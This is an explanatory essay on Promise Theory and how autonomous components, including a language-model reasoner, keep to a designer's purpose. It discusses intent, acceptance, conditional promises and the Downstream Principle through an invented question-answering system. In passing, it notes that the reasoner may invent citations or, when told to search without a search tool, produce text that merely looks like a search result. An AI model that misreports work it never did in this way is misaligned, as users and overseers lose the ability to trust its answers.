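# How a system of autonomous components keeps to an intended purpose: Promise Theory on intent and compliance

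## The problem, and why Promise Theory starts from autonomous components

Promise Theory describes how the parts of a system work together when none of them can fully control the others. Mark Burgess, a physicist and computer scientist then at Oslo University College, proposed it in 2004 for managing computer networks, and later developed it with Jan Bergstra, a computer scientist at the University of Amsterdam. The theory treats every part of a system, whether a person, a machine or a program, as a separate actor that can make commitments only about its own behaviour. A "promise" is a part's declaration of what it intends to do, and a system is a network of promises.

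Promise Theory concerns an old problem in engineering and in organisations. A designer gives a purpose to a whole system, but only its parts act, each on whatever information reaches it. Burgess (2026), in *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents*, asks how "a reasoning system of components" can keep to an intended purpose under those conditions.

### A question-answering system

From here on, the example is an invented system that answers questions from a store of documents. It has four components. The retriever searches the store for passages relevant to a question. The reasoner, a language model, drafts an answer from those passages. The checker compares the draft with the passages. The front end takes the question from the user and displays the answer. The designer's stated purpose is that every answer be supported by at least one document in the store.

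No single component does that. The retriever finds text but never receives the answer. The reasoner writes the answer from the passages it receives, and may fill gaps from its training. The checker can reject a draft but can't search for the document that would have settled the question, and the front end displays whatever it receives. The purpose describes what all four should do together, and it is written in a requirements document that none of them reads.

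The components may also have different owners. Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, describes current AI agents as a wrapper program, a language model from an outside provider and a set of software tools, each with its own author. He notes that the provider may stop answering when the payment runs out. A designer who rents a model from such a provider cannot inspect it or make it respond.

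### The basic terms

An *agent* is any bounded active part of a system, whether human, machine or software, whose interior other agents cannot observe. This is much broader than the usual meaning in AI, and Burgess includes cells and door handles. The person drawing the model decides where the boundaries go. In *Promise Theory*, the main book on the subject, Bergstra and Burgess (2019) note that a car can be one agent or a collection of agents working together. They advise treating any part that can change or act independently as an agent, and a part with access to different information counts as independent. The retriever and the reasoner are therefore two agents, even if one company wrote both and runs them on one machine.

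*Autonomy* means that no outside influence fully determines an agent's behaviour, so the agent can refuse any input. It concerns what passes between components once they are running. The reasoner's code may well determine what the reasoner does, but the front end's request does not. If the request arrives when the reasoner is overloaded, or in a form it cannot parse, repeating the request will not produce an answer. A program can therefore be autonomous and still do what its code dictates. Burgess (2007) acknowledges in *Promise You a Rose Garden*, an essay on system management, that computers do not think and that the promises of machines ultimately come from the humans who control them. For Bergstra and Burgess, programming is how a software agent comes to make suitable promises in the first place.

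The literature varies in how strong it makes this claim. Burgess's 2026 papers present autonomy as a causal fact about what one entity can do to another. *A static theory of promises* (2008), an early joint work with Bergstra, is more modest. It counts every component that can have unique information or act independently as autonomous by axiom, and argues that voluntary cooperation is a pragmatic way to map out a control problem, whatever one believes about the power to oblige. The modest version is easier to defend. Bergstra and Burgess themselves concede that the notion of autonomous intention would have to give way before overwhelming force. A designer who owns all four components and can rewrite them overnight has something close to that force, but even this designer cannot control a particular answer at the moment the reasoner writes it.

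A *promise* is an intention that an agent has made known to others about its own behaviour. *Intent* is an agent's direction towards one of several possible outcomes. It does not require consciousness, and Burgess has defined it in more than one way. An agent can make an intention known without words. For instance, the coloured bands on a resistor indicate a resistance of 500 ohms to within 5%, and Bergstra and Burgess observe that no engineer argues about who made that promise or whether the resistor can think. In the example, the retriever's published interface might specify that it takes a question and returns at most ten passages.

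*Quantitative Promise Theory* (Burgess, 2026) calls a promise a declaration of intention "that may or may not be accurate". It is neither a guarantee nor an obligation. Burgess explained in an interview with Farrow that without a promise, nobody can tell whether a component was unwilling or unable to cooperate, and so whether the problem is a design error or a fault (*promises, promises*, *;login:*, 2007). For example, an answer that no passage supports is a fault if the reasoner had promised to stay within the passages, but a design error if it had promised only to produce fluent answers.

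An *imposition* is an attempt to induce another agent to act without its prior acceptance. Hints, requests and commands all qualify, and Burgess compares this to throwing a ball to someone without arranging it first. If the front end adds the line "use only these passages" to each question, that is an imposition unless the reasoner has already promised to follow such lines. An imposition may still work, but Bergstra and Burgess claim that impositions succeed less often than promises because the receiver is unprepared, and that those that do work usually rely on promises already in place.

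*Assessment* is an agent's own judgement of whether it or another agent kept a promise. Each agent judges from the information it has, and no agent's judgement has priority. The checker may pass an answer because the cited passage contains the right words, while a user who reads the whole document finds that the next paragraph retracts them. In Promise Theory these are two assessments, and neither counts as the truth. This is awkward for a designer whose purpose treats support as a fact about the answer itself.

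*Compliance* is an assessed match between a component's behaviour or state and the promise or policy it accepted. The idea goes back to the theory's founding paper, *An Approach to Understanding Policy Based on Autonomy and Voluntary Cooperation* (Burgess, 2005), in which two machines agree to make the same promise to a third. The third machine measures what it gets from each and so judges their compliance. The definition requires both acceptance by the component and an assessor. If the designer writes a rule that every claim must carry a citation, but the reasoner never accepted it, the reasoner is not complying with the rule even when its output happens to match it.

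### No agent may promise for another

The theory has one basic rule: "No agent may promise anything on behalf of any agent but itself." Burgess says that Promise Theory is entirely about working through the consequences of this rule. In his August 2026 paper, he explains it as a description of what an autonomous entity can be said to control. The word "may" is therefore a little misleading, since it suggests a code of conduct. Anyone can utter a promise about somebody else's behaviour, but doing so gives them no control over the person or machine that would have to do the work.

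Bergstra and Burgess make the point in notation. They write an ordinary promise as

$$S \xrightarrow{\;b\;} R,$$

which means that the sender $S$ promises the receiver $R$ some behaviour $b$ of its own. They then consider whether the theory needs anything richer, such as

$$S[T] \xrightarrow{\;b\;} R,$$

where $S$ makes the promise but a third agent $T$ has the job of keeping it. If $T$ is autonomous, this has no influence on $T$. The most $S$ can do is press $T$ to act as if $T$ had promised $b$ to $R$, and that is an imposition on $T$, which the theory already has a symbol for. The richer form adds nothing.

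Now let $S$ be the front end, $T$ the reasoner, $R$ the user and $b$ sound reasoning. A banner on the front end that reads "our answers are carefully reasoned" is an empty promise of this kind, because the front end cannot promise that the reasoner will reason well. The front end can promise to display only drafts that the checker has passed, to show the cited passage beside each answer, and to put up a notice when no answer comes back. Only the reasoner can promise to draft from the passages, and only the checker can promise to compare the draft with them. The designer's single sentence becomes a list of promises, each made by one component.

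Writing out the list is tedious, but it tends to reveal gaps. Burgess shows this with the Domain Name Service, which turns internet names, such as those of websites, into numerical addresses. A browser sends its requests to a small local program, the resolver, which is supposed to query a remote server. Suppose the server promises to answer the resolver's requests, and the resolver promises to answer the browser's. The resolver can keep its promise by replying "I don't know" to every request, because it has not promised to pass requests on to the server or to use the server's replies. Promises do not pass along a chain, so the server's promise to the resolver does not cover the browser. The resolver has to make those two further promises to close the gap.

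The front end in the example has the same loophole. If it promises only to reply to every question, it can keep that promise by declining them all. The designer's stated purpose does not forbid this either, since a system that never answers never gives an unsupported answer. Somebody would have to notice that the purpose, as worded, does not require the system to be useful.

Burgess says that one could have found the weak points of the name service without promises, but that promises let one find them from a simple drawing before learning the details of any particular software. That claim is fair and fairly modest. In the book, Bergstra and Burgess set the more ambitious goal of collecting enough promises that an imaginary onlooker with access to all the information could see the whole operation as a single entity making a single promise.

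### Where the theory came from

Promise Theory came out of system administration, where the usual way to manage many computers was to send them instructions from a central point and expect them to obey. In Linux Journal's *Promise Theory* (2014), Burgess objected that an instructor decides what a machine should do from somewhere else, and so lacks information about local conditions. Two instructors who do not know of each other can also send conflicting orders to the same machine, and then no part of the system has the information to resolve the conflict. Burgess's own configuration software, CFEngine, had worked through autonomous programs since 1993, and he wanted a theory that fitted it.

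He gave Farrow a less tidy account. He had been looking at other people's attempts to express policy in modal logic (the logic of what is necessary, possible or permitted), and was growing depressed because they seemed a waste of time. He was also working with two colleagues at Telenor, the Norwegian telecoms company, on ranking methods like those used by search engines, and wondered whether these could pinpoint problems in a computer network. It struck him that a network's success depends on what its individual nodes do for each other, and that the average behaviour of components mattered more than the passing events that administrators spent their time monitoring.

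Burgess dates the proposal to 2004 in his recent papers and to 2005 in the Linux Journal article. In the founding paper, published in 2005, he considers networks in which nobody can issue orders, and gives the example of privately owned devices moving around a shopping mall. He assumes for simplicity that agents always keep their promises. He later dropped that assumption, and the definition he and Bergstra now use refers to intended "but as yet unverified" behaviour. Bergstra, whom Burgess thanks in the 2005 paper, soon became a co-author. The two introduced impositions as a companion to promises in *Promises, Impositions, and other Directionals* (2014), and published the first edition of their book the same year.

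### What kind of theory it is

In the slides *An Introduction to Promise Theory*, Burgess (2006) describes the theory as a combination of graph theory and set theory. In the graph, agents are points, and each promise is an arrow from the agent that makes it to the agent that receives it. Set theory describes the label on each arrow, which picks out a range from a domain of possible behaviours. In Burgess's example from the founding paper, one agent promises another access to a database within a time $q$. The promise narrows $q$ from $[0,\infty)$ to $0 < q < 10$ milliseconds. One can then check the graph for missing arrows and for labels that contradict each other.

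This makes Promise Theory a language for describing systems, not a piece of software. *A Promise Theory Perspective on Data Networks* (2014) describes it as "a descriptive algebra". The same paper leaves the actions by which agents keep their promises outside the theory's scope and assumes that suitable actions take place. That is a large assumption for the question-answering system. An arrow from the checker labelled "compares every draft with its passages" shows the designer that someone has thought about checking, but not whether the checker does it well.

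Bergstra and Burgess call their account semi-formal, report that they found no satisfactory logic of promises, and say that promises reduce uncertainty but don't offer guarantees. A complete promise diagram of the example would therefore specify the system and mark where it could fail, but it would not prove that the answers are true or that the system is safe. Bergstra and Burgess also warn readers against treating the assumption of autonomous components as a case for decentralised systems, since an autonomous agent can promise to follow orders.

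Nearly all of the literature on Promise Theory comes from Burgess and a small circle of collaborators, and few people outside that circle have tested it. In August 2026 Burgess wrote that it had had "limited impact until the recent interest in AI agents". According to the book, Bergstra and Burgess originally called their formal version "micropromises", to mark it as one of several possible formalisations, and dropped the prefix because nobody had challenged the model. The lack of challenges is weak evidence that the model is right, because the theory has had so few outside readers.

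## What it means for a component or a whole system to have an intent

Whether the question-answering system gives only supported answers depends partly on what its components aim to do. Promise Theory therefore needs to explain what it means for a program, or for four programs together, to have an aim. Burgess gave one explanation in April 2026 and another in June, and they don't always agree.

### Selection and bias

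In April 2026, Burgess defined intent as "a selection of a single course of action" from several possible ones, where the outcome satisfies certain constraints. The checker, which can pass or reject each draft, has an intent if it selects one of these and the result meets some condition, such as "no claim reaches the user without a matching passage". An older definition in *Promise Theory* has the agent select an outcome by optimising some criterion for success, and compares this to taking one road at a crossroads. The 2026 definition is weaker, since a course of action can satisfy a constraint without being the best one available.

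Burgess separates intent from free will and consciousness. By his definition, free will requires an agent to make its own selection, without interference, from alternatives it has put together itself. Consciousness requires an agent to reason about its own state and its surroundings, and to compose the list of alternatives. Intent requires only the selection. His example of a simple mechanism that selects is a car's automatic gearbox, which picks from a set of gears that engineers specified. But he also relates intent to "a cognitive awareness of an agent's situation", which makes the distinction a little less clear because a gearbox seems to lack such awareness.

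In the June definition, Burgess calls intent a "persistent and coherent behavioural bias" that appears as a stable probability distribution over times that are long compared with single observations. To find the checker's intent in this sense, someone would give it a thousand drafts and count the verdicts. If, week after week, it rejects about 95% of the unsupported drafts and 3% of the supported ones, it has a steady bias against unsupported drafts.

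The April definition concerns something that happens inside the agent. Promise Theory assumes that no agent can observe another's interior, so outsiders can measure only the June kind of intent. This matters because it is easy to construct cases where one kind is present without the other.

Suppose a new checker is running with a rule to reject any draft that contains an unmatched claim, but has not yet received a draft. It already has an intent in the April sense, if adopting a rule counts as selecting a course of action. But it has no record of behaviour, so an observer using the June definition has nothing to measure. Burgess seems to want to credit the checker with an intent anyway, because he writes later in the June paper that an intention "does not imply the generation of any events", which fits badly with a definition based on behaviour.

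One way to reconcile them is to treat the stable distribution as a propensity. Burgess distinguishes propensities, which are theoretical predictions made without data, from probabilities that count past events. On this reading, the new checker has a stable distribution as soon as its rule is in place. But then nobody can infer the checker's intent from a record of its verdicts, and the June definition loses its main advantage.

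Suppose a bug makes an old checker read only the first 500 words of each passage, so it rejects every draft whose support comes later. It has done this at a steady rate for months. Under the June definition, the checker intends to reject such drafts. Under the April definition, each verdict is still a selection, but the pattern is not, because no programmer or program ever chose "reject drafts with late support" from a set of options. Most engineers would call the pattern a fault, but the June definition has no category for faults because its only criterion is whether the bias is stable.

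The definitions also differ on timing. If the designer replaces the rule, the checker's selection changes at once, but the distribution of its last thousand verdicts still reflects the old rule for some time. Burgess acknowledges this lag when he discusses promises that change.

The April definition better describes what a single component has set out to do. But outsiders can't observe that intent directly, so they have to rely on what someone built the component for, what it declares, or what they can infer from watching it.

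### Proxy, declared and inferred intent

The obvious view of a simple machine is that its intent belongs to whoever made it. *Promise Theory* says that inanimate objects are often "proxies for human intent". On this view, the checker has no aims of its own and stands in for its programmer. This explains the bug well, because the programmer never meant the checker to stop at 500 words, so nobody intended the rejections.

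However, Burgess calls the proxy view cumbersome in a footnote to the April paper. A door handle still promises to open the door long after its inventor has died, and its users don't need to trace the promise back to anyone. The view is even more awkward for the reasoner, because one company trained the language model, another wrote the program around it, and the designer wrote the instructions. If the reasoner tends to fill gaps in the passages with plausible dates, probably none of the three wanted that, and it would be odd to say that it expresses the intent of any one of them.

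A promise is declared intent, and it avoids the question of authorship. Bergstra and Burgess add that anyone may treat an intention as a promise, even if it only leaked out. If the checker's configuration file ends up on a public server with the line "reject unmatched claims", users may fairly take that line as a promise, even though nobody addressed it to them.

A declaration can be false. Burgess holds that a promise should make the promised behaviour at least as likely as it would have been without the promise, but a dishonest agent's promise may make it less likely. He also says that a promise may be considered a lie if it produces no events that fulfil it. Taken literally, that is too strong, because a fire alarm's promise to sound if there is a fire would count as a lie in any building that never catches fire.

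When a component has declared nothing, an observer can try to infer its intent from what it does. Burgess uses Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. For a promise $\pi$ and an observed event $e$,

$$P(\pi \mid e) = \frac{P(e \mid \pi)\,P(\pi)}{P(e)}.$$

The left side is the probability that the agent made the promise, given the event. The right side contains the probability of the event if the agent made the promise, the observer's prior estimate of the probability that it did, and the overall probability of the event.

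Burgess gives no worked numbers, but the checker can supply some. Suppose the designer rents a checker without documentation, and wonders whether it promises to reject drafts that contain a date missing from the passages. Say that half of all such products make this promise. Those that do reject such drafts 90% of the time, and the others reject them 30% of the time for unrelated reasons. After one rejection, the probability that this checker made the promise rises from 50% to

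$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.5}{0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.3 \times 0.5} = 75\%.$$

If the verdicts are independent, the probability is above 99% after five rejections in a row. All of this depends on the figures of 50%, 90% and 30%, which the designer would need a source for. Burgess describes guessing the overall probability of an event as "the usual Bayesian handwaving".

If the vendor confirms that the checker never made any such promise, however, $P(\pi)$ is zero, and no number of rejections can raise it. This matches Burgess's rule that an event which appears to fulfil a promise never given is not evidence of actual intent. If the checker rejects one draft with a wrong date, it may have rejected it for another reason. Burgess allows that enough repetitions might be evidence of "an effective intention, or an inherited bias". Those are very different findings for a designer, and counting more rejections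 won't show which is correct.

Inferring intent also requires repetition, and complicated behaviour seldom repeats. Burgess notes that longer sequences of events are less likely to recur, with frequency typically falling as a power of the length. The checker's verdicts are short and come in thousands, but a component that works through a hundred steps to answer one difficult question may never take the same hundred steps again, so there is no stable distribution of whole sequences to observe. The observer has to group different sequences together as attempts at the same thing, which means already assuming something about what the component was trying to do.

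In another footnote, Burgess writes that "any two strategies that lead to the same outcome have equivalent intent". One checker might compare each claim with the passages, while another only checks whether each claim has a citation mark. As long as the reasoner cites honestly, both return the same verdicts, so by this principle they have the same intent. Their verdicts differ only when the reasoner invents a citation. The designer needs to know about this difference before that happens, but can't learn it from a record of past verdicts. Burgess (2025), in *γ(3,4) 'Attention' in Cognitive Agents*, a paper on how agents select information, had earlier warned that statistical analysis "washes away specific contexts" while the intentionality behind a process remains critical to its meaning. That warning is a good argument against relying on his later definition alone.

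### Alignment as the intent of a whole

The June definition works better for whole systems than the April one. Nothing in the question-answering system selects a course of action for all four components, so it is unclear how the April definition applies to them together, unless one treats the four as a single agent. The June definition avoids this problem because it refers to a bias in behaviour, and one can count the system's answers just as one counts the checker's verdicts.

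On this basis, Burgess proposes that the alignment of agents provides "a scalable definition of intent". He has in mind something like magnetism, and cites a physics model in which each atom carries a small arrow that can point in any direction. The arrows' effects cancel if they point at random, but if most line up, the material as a whole has a direction that no single atom set. Similarly, a population of agents has an intent to the extent that its members tend towards the same outcome, and this can be measured for ten agents or ten million.

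The measure of alignment is Shannon's entropy, which comes from information theory and expresses how spread out a set of probabilities is:

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i \log_2 p_i .$$

Here $N$ is the number of possible outcomes and $p_i$ is the share of cases that end in outcome $i$. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit. Suppose the designer runs eight copies of the reasoner on the same question, and each copy can do one of four things: answer from the passages, answer from its training, decline, or ask the user to clarify. If two copies do each, every $p_i$ is ¼ and

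$$H = -4 \times \tfrac{1}{4}\log_2 \tfrac{1}{4} = 2 \text{ bits},$$

which is the maximum for four outcomes. If all eight do the same thing, one $p_i$ is 1, the others are 0, and $H$ is 0. Burgess suggests that in a swarm, a leaderless group of similar agents, 80% may stay together while the rest explore at random. With 80% on one outcome and the remainder spread evenly over the other three, $H$ is about 1.04 bits.

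In the April paper, Burgess applies the formula to the outcomes of a single exchange between two agents, sampled over time. When he discusses swarms, he applies it to many agents. These two uses can give opposite results. If each of the eight copies of the reasoner never changes its choice, but the copies are split evenly between the four options, then each copy's own record has an entropy of 0 while the group's entropy is 2 bits. If all eight copies switch together from one option to the next, spending equal time on each, the group has an entropy of 0 at any moment and each copy's record has 2 bits. The June definition requires persistence, so the second group should not count as having an intent, even though its members always agree.

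### Agreement is not service

Low entropy indicates that agents agree with each other, not that they serve the purpose the designer assigned. $H$ is 0 whether all eight copies use the passages or all eight ignore them and answer from their training. Agreement that doesn't serve the assigned purpose is quite likely here, because the copies share one model and its tendencies.

Entropy can even be lower when a system fails than when it works. When the example works as designed, each of the four components does a different job, so the entropy of their activities is 2 bits. If all four started drafting answers, the entropy would fall to 0 and the system would stop working. A system with a division of labour therefore needs its entropy measured over its final results rather than its components' activities. In the conclusion of the June paper, Burgess describes intent as aligning with the outcomes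 of paths of reasoning, which seems compatible with this.

The measured entropy also depends on how the designer sorts the outcomes. Burgess says that a successful model depends on the choice of categories. Suppose the eight reasoners are split evenly between the four options. If the designer counts only "answered" and "did not answer", the entropy drops from 2 bits to 1, even though the reasoners' behaviour hasn't changed.

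To measure service to a purpose, one has to put the purpose into the calculation. A standard tool for this is relative entropy, which measures how far one distribution is from another. Burgess uses it in the June paper for a different problem, how a brain might fit its internal model to what it senses. Let $q_i$ be the observed shares and $p_i$ now stand for the shares the designer wants:

$$D = \sum_{i} q_i \log_2 \frac{q_i}{p_i}.$$

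Suppose the designer wants 97% of responses to come from the passages and will tolerate 1% from each of the other three options. $D$ is about 0.04 bits if all eight reasoners use the passages, 6.6 bits if all eight answer from their training, and 3 bits if they split evenly between the four options. The divided group is therefore closer to the purpose than the group that is unanimous and wrong, whereas plain entropy ranks them the other way round. The designer still has to supply the target, because the agents' alignment with each other would not have produced it.

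Neither number explains why the agents behave as they do. Burgess points out that an observer who calculates the distribution of a flock of birds has no influence on the birds. The cause has to lie in the signals that pass between them. The agents typically don't know how many others there are, so they can't calculate the shares themselves. A designer who measures low entropy learns that something is keeping the components together, but still has to find the promises or shared influences responsible.

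In the April paper, Burgess observes that certainty of intent on a large scale does not uniquely determine the small-scale details. For example, the system might produce supported answers 99% of the time because the checker catches the reasoner's errors, or because the reasoner makes few errors and the checker passes everything. The overall distribution is the same in both cases, but only in the first would the system withstand a worse reasoner.

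### Whether this is intention at all

Many philosophers would say that Burgess has described regularity and called it intention. *Promise Theory* is open to this objection when it gives the example of a river in flood that carves a new route "to its goal: the ocean". The river's behaviour is persistent and coherent, but it is hard to see what we add by saying that the river intends to reach the sea.

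Michael Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) makes the objection more specific. For Bratman, intentions are parts of larger plans. An agent that intends to do something treats the matter as settled, works out the means, and rules out conflicting options. He also distinguishes what an agent intends from what it merely expects to bring about. Suppose the checker takes longer over long drafts and so delays long answers. The delay is as stable as the checker's other behavior, but it is not the checker's purpose. The June definition cannot distinguish this side effect from an intended effect. Bratman's account suggests testing the checker by blocking its usual means and observing what it does. If the passages fail to arrive, a checker that intended to keep unsupported answers from users would request the passages again or hold the draft back, whereas a checker with only a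 bias might pass everything because it found no mismatch.

Daniel Dennett, in *The Intentional Stance* (1987), is much closer to Burgess. He holds that anything whose behaviour we can reliably and extensively predict by treating it as a rational agent, with beliefs and desires, really does have them. He would include some machines. But the treatment must let us predict something we couldn't predict without it. Saying that a lectern wants to stay where it is predicts only what everyone already knew. The river fails this test because gravity and the shape of the land predict its course. The faulty checker also fails, because anyone who knows about the 500-word limit can predict its rejections without mentioning intent.

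Bergstra and Burgess reply, under the heading "No special status for humans", that philosophers have almost exclusively tried to reserve intent and promises for people, while scientists keep finding supposedly human traits elsewhere in some similar form. It is harmless to say that a particle "wants" to minimise its energy, because most such choices have nothing to do with conscious thought. Burgess extends the argument to people in the April paper, suggesting that free will is probably an "emotionally satisfying illusion". A person's choice seems free because nobody sees the process behind it, and the same is true of a machine's.

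This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks that only humans or conscious beings can have intentions, but it doesn't answer the objection drawn from Bratman and Dennett. A machine could pass both the test of blocked means and the test of predictive value, since neither depends on an agent's species. Burgess could answer that his theory covers cells, resistors and companies, so it needs a thinner notion of intent that doesn't require plans. That is a reasonable choice of vocabulary. But the thinner notion supports predictions only while conditions stay the same, and Burgess himself warns that anyone who relies on data alone runs the risk that circumstances have changed. For example, the checker that only counts citation marks has a stable bias until the reasoner invents a citation.

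## How a promise is made and accepted, and how it differs from an obligation

The reasoner can ignore every passage it receives, however steady the retriever's bias towards finding good ones. One component's intent affects another only when the second accepts what the first offers. Promise Theory therefore describes each exchange with two promises, one from each component, where most engineering diagrams use a single arrow.

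### Offer, acceptance and overlap

The sender $S$ makes an *offer promise*, written $+b$, to provide some behaviour or information $b$. The receiver $R$ makes a separate *acceptance promise*, written $-b$, to take it:

$$S \xrightarrow{+b} R, \qquad R \xrightarrow{-b} S.$$

Each promise constrains only the agent that makes it. Influence passes from $S$ to $R$ only if both keep their promises, and $R$ then assesses what it received. The promises can come in either order. *Promise Theory* allows an agent to promise to use a service that nobody offers yet, though it can't keep that promise until somebody offers it.

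An offer and an acceptance seldom match exactly, and what passes is their overlap, $b_S \cap b_R$. Suppose the store holds four kinds of document: scanned letters ($a$), web pages ($b$), plain text ($c$) and spreadsheets ($d$). The retriever offers the first three, and the reasoner accepts the last three. Then

$$\{a, b, c\} \cap \{b, c, d\} = \{b, c\},$$

and only web pages and plain text get through. The retriever may spend time fetching scanned letters that the reasoner discards, while the reasoner stands ready for spreadsheets that never come. Neither has broken a promise. Burgess counts the wasted effort as a risk that every sender takes, since a receiver may be unable or unwilling to take what the sender delivers.

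An onlooker's expectations depend on which of the two promises it knows about. An engineer who has read only the retriever's documentation expects scanned letters to work, while one who has read only the reasoner's documentation expects spreadsheets to work. Bergstra and Burgess point out that only someone who knows both promises expects the overlap, which they call the "effective action".

In *Promise Theory*, the content of a promise has a type, such as "passages", and a constraint, such as "between 1 and 10 per question", and the overlap rule applies to both. If the reasoner accepts at most 6 passages, the retriever and reasoner agree on anything from 1 to 6. Sending 9 would be outside the agreement, but the formula doesn't determine what happens next. The reasoner might read the first 6 or reject the whole batch, and somebody has to write a further promise to specify which.

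The reliability of an exchange also depends on both components. If the retriever keeps its promise for 90% of questions, the reasoner keeps its acceptance promise for 95%, and their failures are independent, the exchange succeeds for 0.9 × 0.95 = 85.5% of questions. Testing only the retriever would miss about a third of the failures.

Bergstra and Burgess are less clear about what an acceptance promise commits the receiver to. They first say that it implies only acquiring information, but shortly afterwards define it as acquiring the information and intending to employ it "somehow". The difference matters for a language model, which can accept all the passages in the first sense, by taking them into its input, and still write the answer from its training. A designer who wants supported answers needs a more explicit promise, such as "draft each claim from a passage".

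### Promises with conditions

The reasoner can't unconditionally promise the front end a supported answer, because it needs passages from the retriever. But it can make a *conditional promise*, written $b|c$, to deliver $b$ (now the draft answer) if it receives $c$ (the set of passages).

Burgess says this is not yet a promise by itself. The front end can't tell whether the reasoner has a source of passages or plans to get any. A reasoner that never connected to the retriever could send nothing for years without breaking $b|c$. Bergstra and Burgess likewise call "I promise X if I can" an evasion, because it leaves the condition open and commits the speaker to nothing.

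To complete the promise, the reasoner must also promise to obtain and use the passages, and must let the front end know this. The full set is

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{retriever} &\xrightarrow{+c} \text{reasoner},\\
\text{reasoner} &\xrightarrow{-c} \text{retriever},\\
\text{reasoner} &\xrightarrow{-c} \text{front end},\\
\text{reasoner} &\xrightarrow{+b|c} \text{front end}.
\end{aligned}
$$

No passages travel along the arrow in the third line. The reasoner only uses it to tell the front end that it has arranged for them. *Promise Theory* calls this an "assisted promise", which is similar but not identical to a plain promise of $b$. The front end may have no information about which component is the assistant, here the retriever, so it has to assess the retriever's reliability through the reasoner.

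The word "similar" slightly overstates the case, because the reasoner can promise to ask for passages and to use them, but it can't make the retriever deliver them. If nothing arrives, the condition is false, and by the book's rule the promise to answer becomes empty. The front end is left waiting for something that no component has promised. A careful designer would add a second conditional promise for that case, to return a notice that the search found nothing. Together, the two promises would cover every question. Longer chains, in which the retriever depends on another supplier, need many more promises.

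Two conditional promises can also block each other. Suppose the retriever promises passages if the reasoner supplies a search phrase, and the reasoner promises a search phrase if it first gets some passages. Both promises may be sincere, but neither component will ever act. Bergstra and Burgess compare this to a car engine at rest, which needs a starter motor to set the cycle going. One component has to drop its condition and act first. For instance, the reasoner could send the user's own words as the search phrase.

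### Impositions and prompts

An imposition is made without the receiver's promise to accept it, so it may catch the receiver unprepared. Burgess adds that the sender can't tell whether the receiver has noticed the imposition or has any reason to comply. A failed imposition is also difficult to repair. The sender can only impose again, because it doesn't control the receiver's behaviour, whereas an agent that breaks a promise can correct its own.

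*Promise Theory* lists three ways influence can pass between two agents: one offers and the other accepts; one says "take this" and the other promises to take it; or one says "give me this" and the other promises to give it. Each involves at least one promise. An agent that demands something is not necessarily ready to receive it. For example, a program can request data that its own firewall then blocks.

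Burgess illustrates the contrast with two internet protocols. TCP, which he classes as a promise, sets up a connection with the other machine before it sends any data. UDP, which he classes as an imposition, sends packets to an address without checking that anything there is listening. UDP has still long carried most queries to the Domain Name Service, and it works because name servers already listen for them. This fits the claim that successful impositions rely on promises already in place. Similarly, an order sent to a shop that has promised to take orders is an imposition, and it usually works. Bergstra and Burgess show that one can also describe such an order as the customer using a standing offer by the shop, and that some observers could not tell the two apart. The weak impositions are therefore those that nobody has agreed to accept. Bergstra and Burgess argue that these are weak from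 the definition of autonomy, and do not count how often real commands fail.

A prompt to a language model has a similar status, as a loose constraint on what the provider has configured the model to offer. Training and settings fix a range of possible responses, and the prompt makes some of them more likely but can't add new ones. If the model can answer from passages, answer from its training, or decline, then "use only these passages" makes the first more likely. If the reasoner has no search tool, an instruction to search the store again won't produce a search, though it may produce text that looks like the result of one.

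Providers train their models to follow instructions, so the prompt is rarely an imposition without any promise to accept it. It is closer to the order sent to the shop, because the training serves as a broad promise to accept orders. But that promise is vague about which instructions the model will follow, how closely, and which take priority if two conflict. The model may also interpret the words differently from their author. The designer is therefore better off expecting "use only these passages" to raise the proportion of supported drafts, and leaving the checker in place.

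### The Downstream Principle

Because nothing passes until the receiver accepts, the receiver can always stop an exchange. Burgess turns this into the *Downstream Principle*, under which whoever receives the offer has the final decision over the outcome. He concludes that if a supplier fails, the receiver "only has its own policy to blame", because it could have arranged several suppliers or planned for the failure. He adds that it doesn't help to blame the newspaper for bad news, or the chatbot for a bad answer.

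*Promise Theory* gives the example of a doctor who promises that some pills will cure a patient. If the patient doesn't take them, the responsibility for being cured lies with the patient. That seems right, but a patient might take the pills and stay ill because the pharmacy filled the bottle with chalk. A receiver can prevent the promised outcome by refusing what is offered, but would be responsible for the outcome in every case only if they could also make it happen.

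The principle is better as advice on where to put safeguards. Bergstra and Burgess argue that the agent furthest downstream has the access and the opportunity to correct or absorb faults from upstream. They note that this conflicts with root cause analysis, which traces a failure back to where it began. When the retriever returns nothing, the reasoner can try another retriever or decline to answer, but the retriever can't do either for it.

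Suppose the designer follows this advice and connects a second retriever. Each one returns usable passages for 90% of questions. If their failures are independent, both fail for 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of questions, so the reasoner gets passages for 99%. But two retrievers that search the same store both fail whenever the store is down. If the store is down for 5% of questions, which accounts for half of each retriever's failures, the chance that both fail is

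$$0.05 + 0.95 \times \left(\frac{0.05}{0.95}\right)^2 \approx 5.3\%,$$

and the success rate is only about 94.7%. If the store causes all the failures, the second retriever adds nothing, and the rate stays at 90%.

The shared fault is awkward for the principle because Promise Theory also assumes that agents cannot see inside one another. The reasoner cannot discover that its two suppliers depend on one store unless they promise to reveal it. Bergstra and Burgess accept that whatever happens beyond the next agent in the chain is outside the receiver's control, and so outside its responsibility. The calculation also assumes that the reasoner detects the first retriever's failure, which is easy if the retriever returns nothing but much harder if it returns plausible passages on the wrong subject.

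A more serious problem is that some users have no second supplier. For example, an employer might give a clerk this question-answering system and block all others. If the clerk acts on an unsupported answer and harm follows, the blame under this principle seems to fall on the person with the least control.

Burgess would reply that there are two kinds of responsibility. *Causal responsibility* refers to an agent's freedom to obtain the service elsewhere. *Moral responsibility*, or culpability, is a human judgement about whether an outcome came from good or bad intent, and he holds that it can be formalised only as a norm or in law. By these definitions, the clerk has almost no causal responsibility, because the service is not available elsewhere, and no moral responsibility, because the clerk meant no harm.

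This reply protects the clerk, but Burgess partly withdraws it by adding that an agent with no choice has effectively promised away its independence, and that users are always responsible for their own use of a service because nobody forced them. The clerk made no such promise, and the employer came close to forcing the clerk. The book suggests, more carefully, that failing to find an alternative may count as negligence, "unless the agent's hands are tied by other considerations".

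The definition of moral responsibility also has a gap, since it mentions only intent. A vendor that never tests its retriever may intend no harm, but most people, and perhaps a court, would hold it partly to blame for the result. "Causal responsibility" is an odd name for what Burgess defines, which is closer to freedom to act. Read that way, the principle points to whoever could have arranged a fallback. In the clerk's case that is the employer, who could have bought a second system or paid somebody to check the answers.

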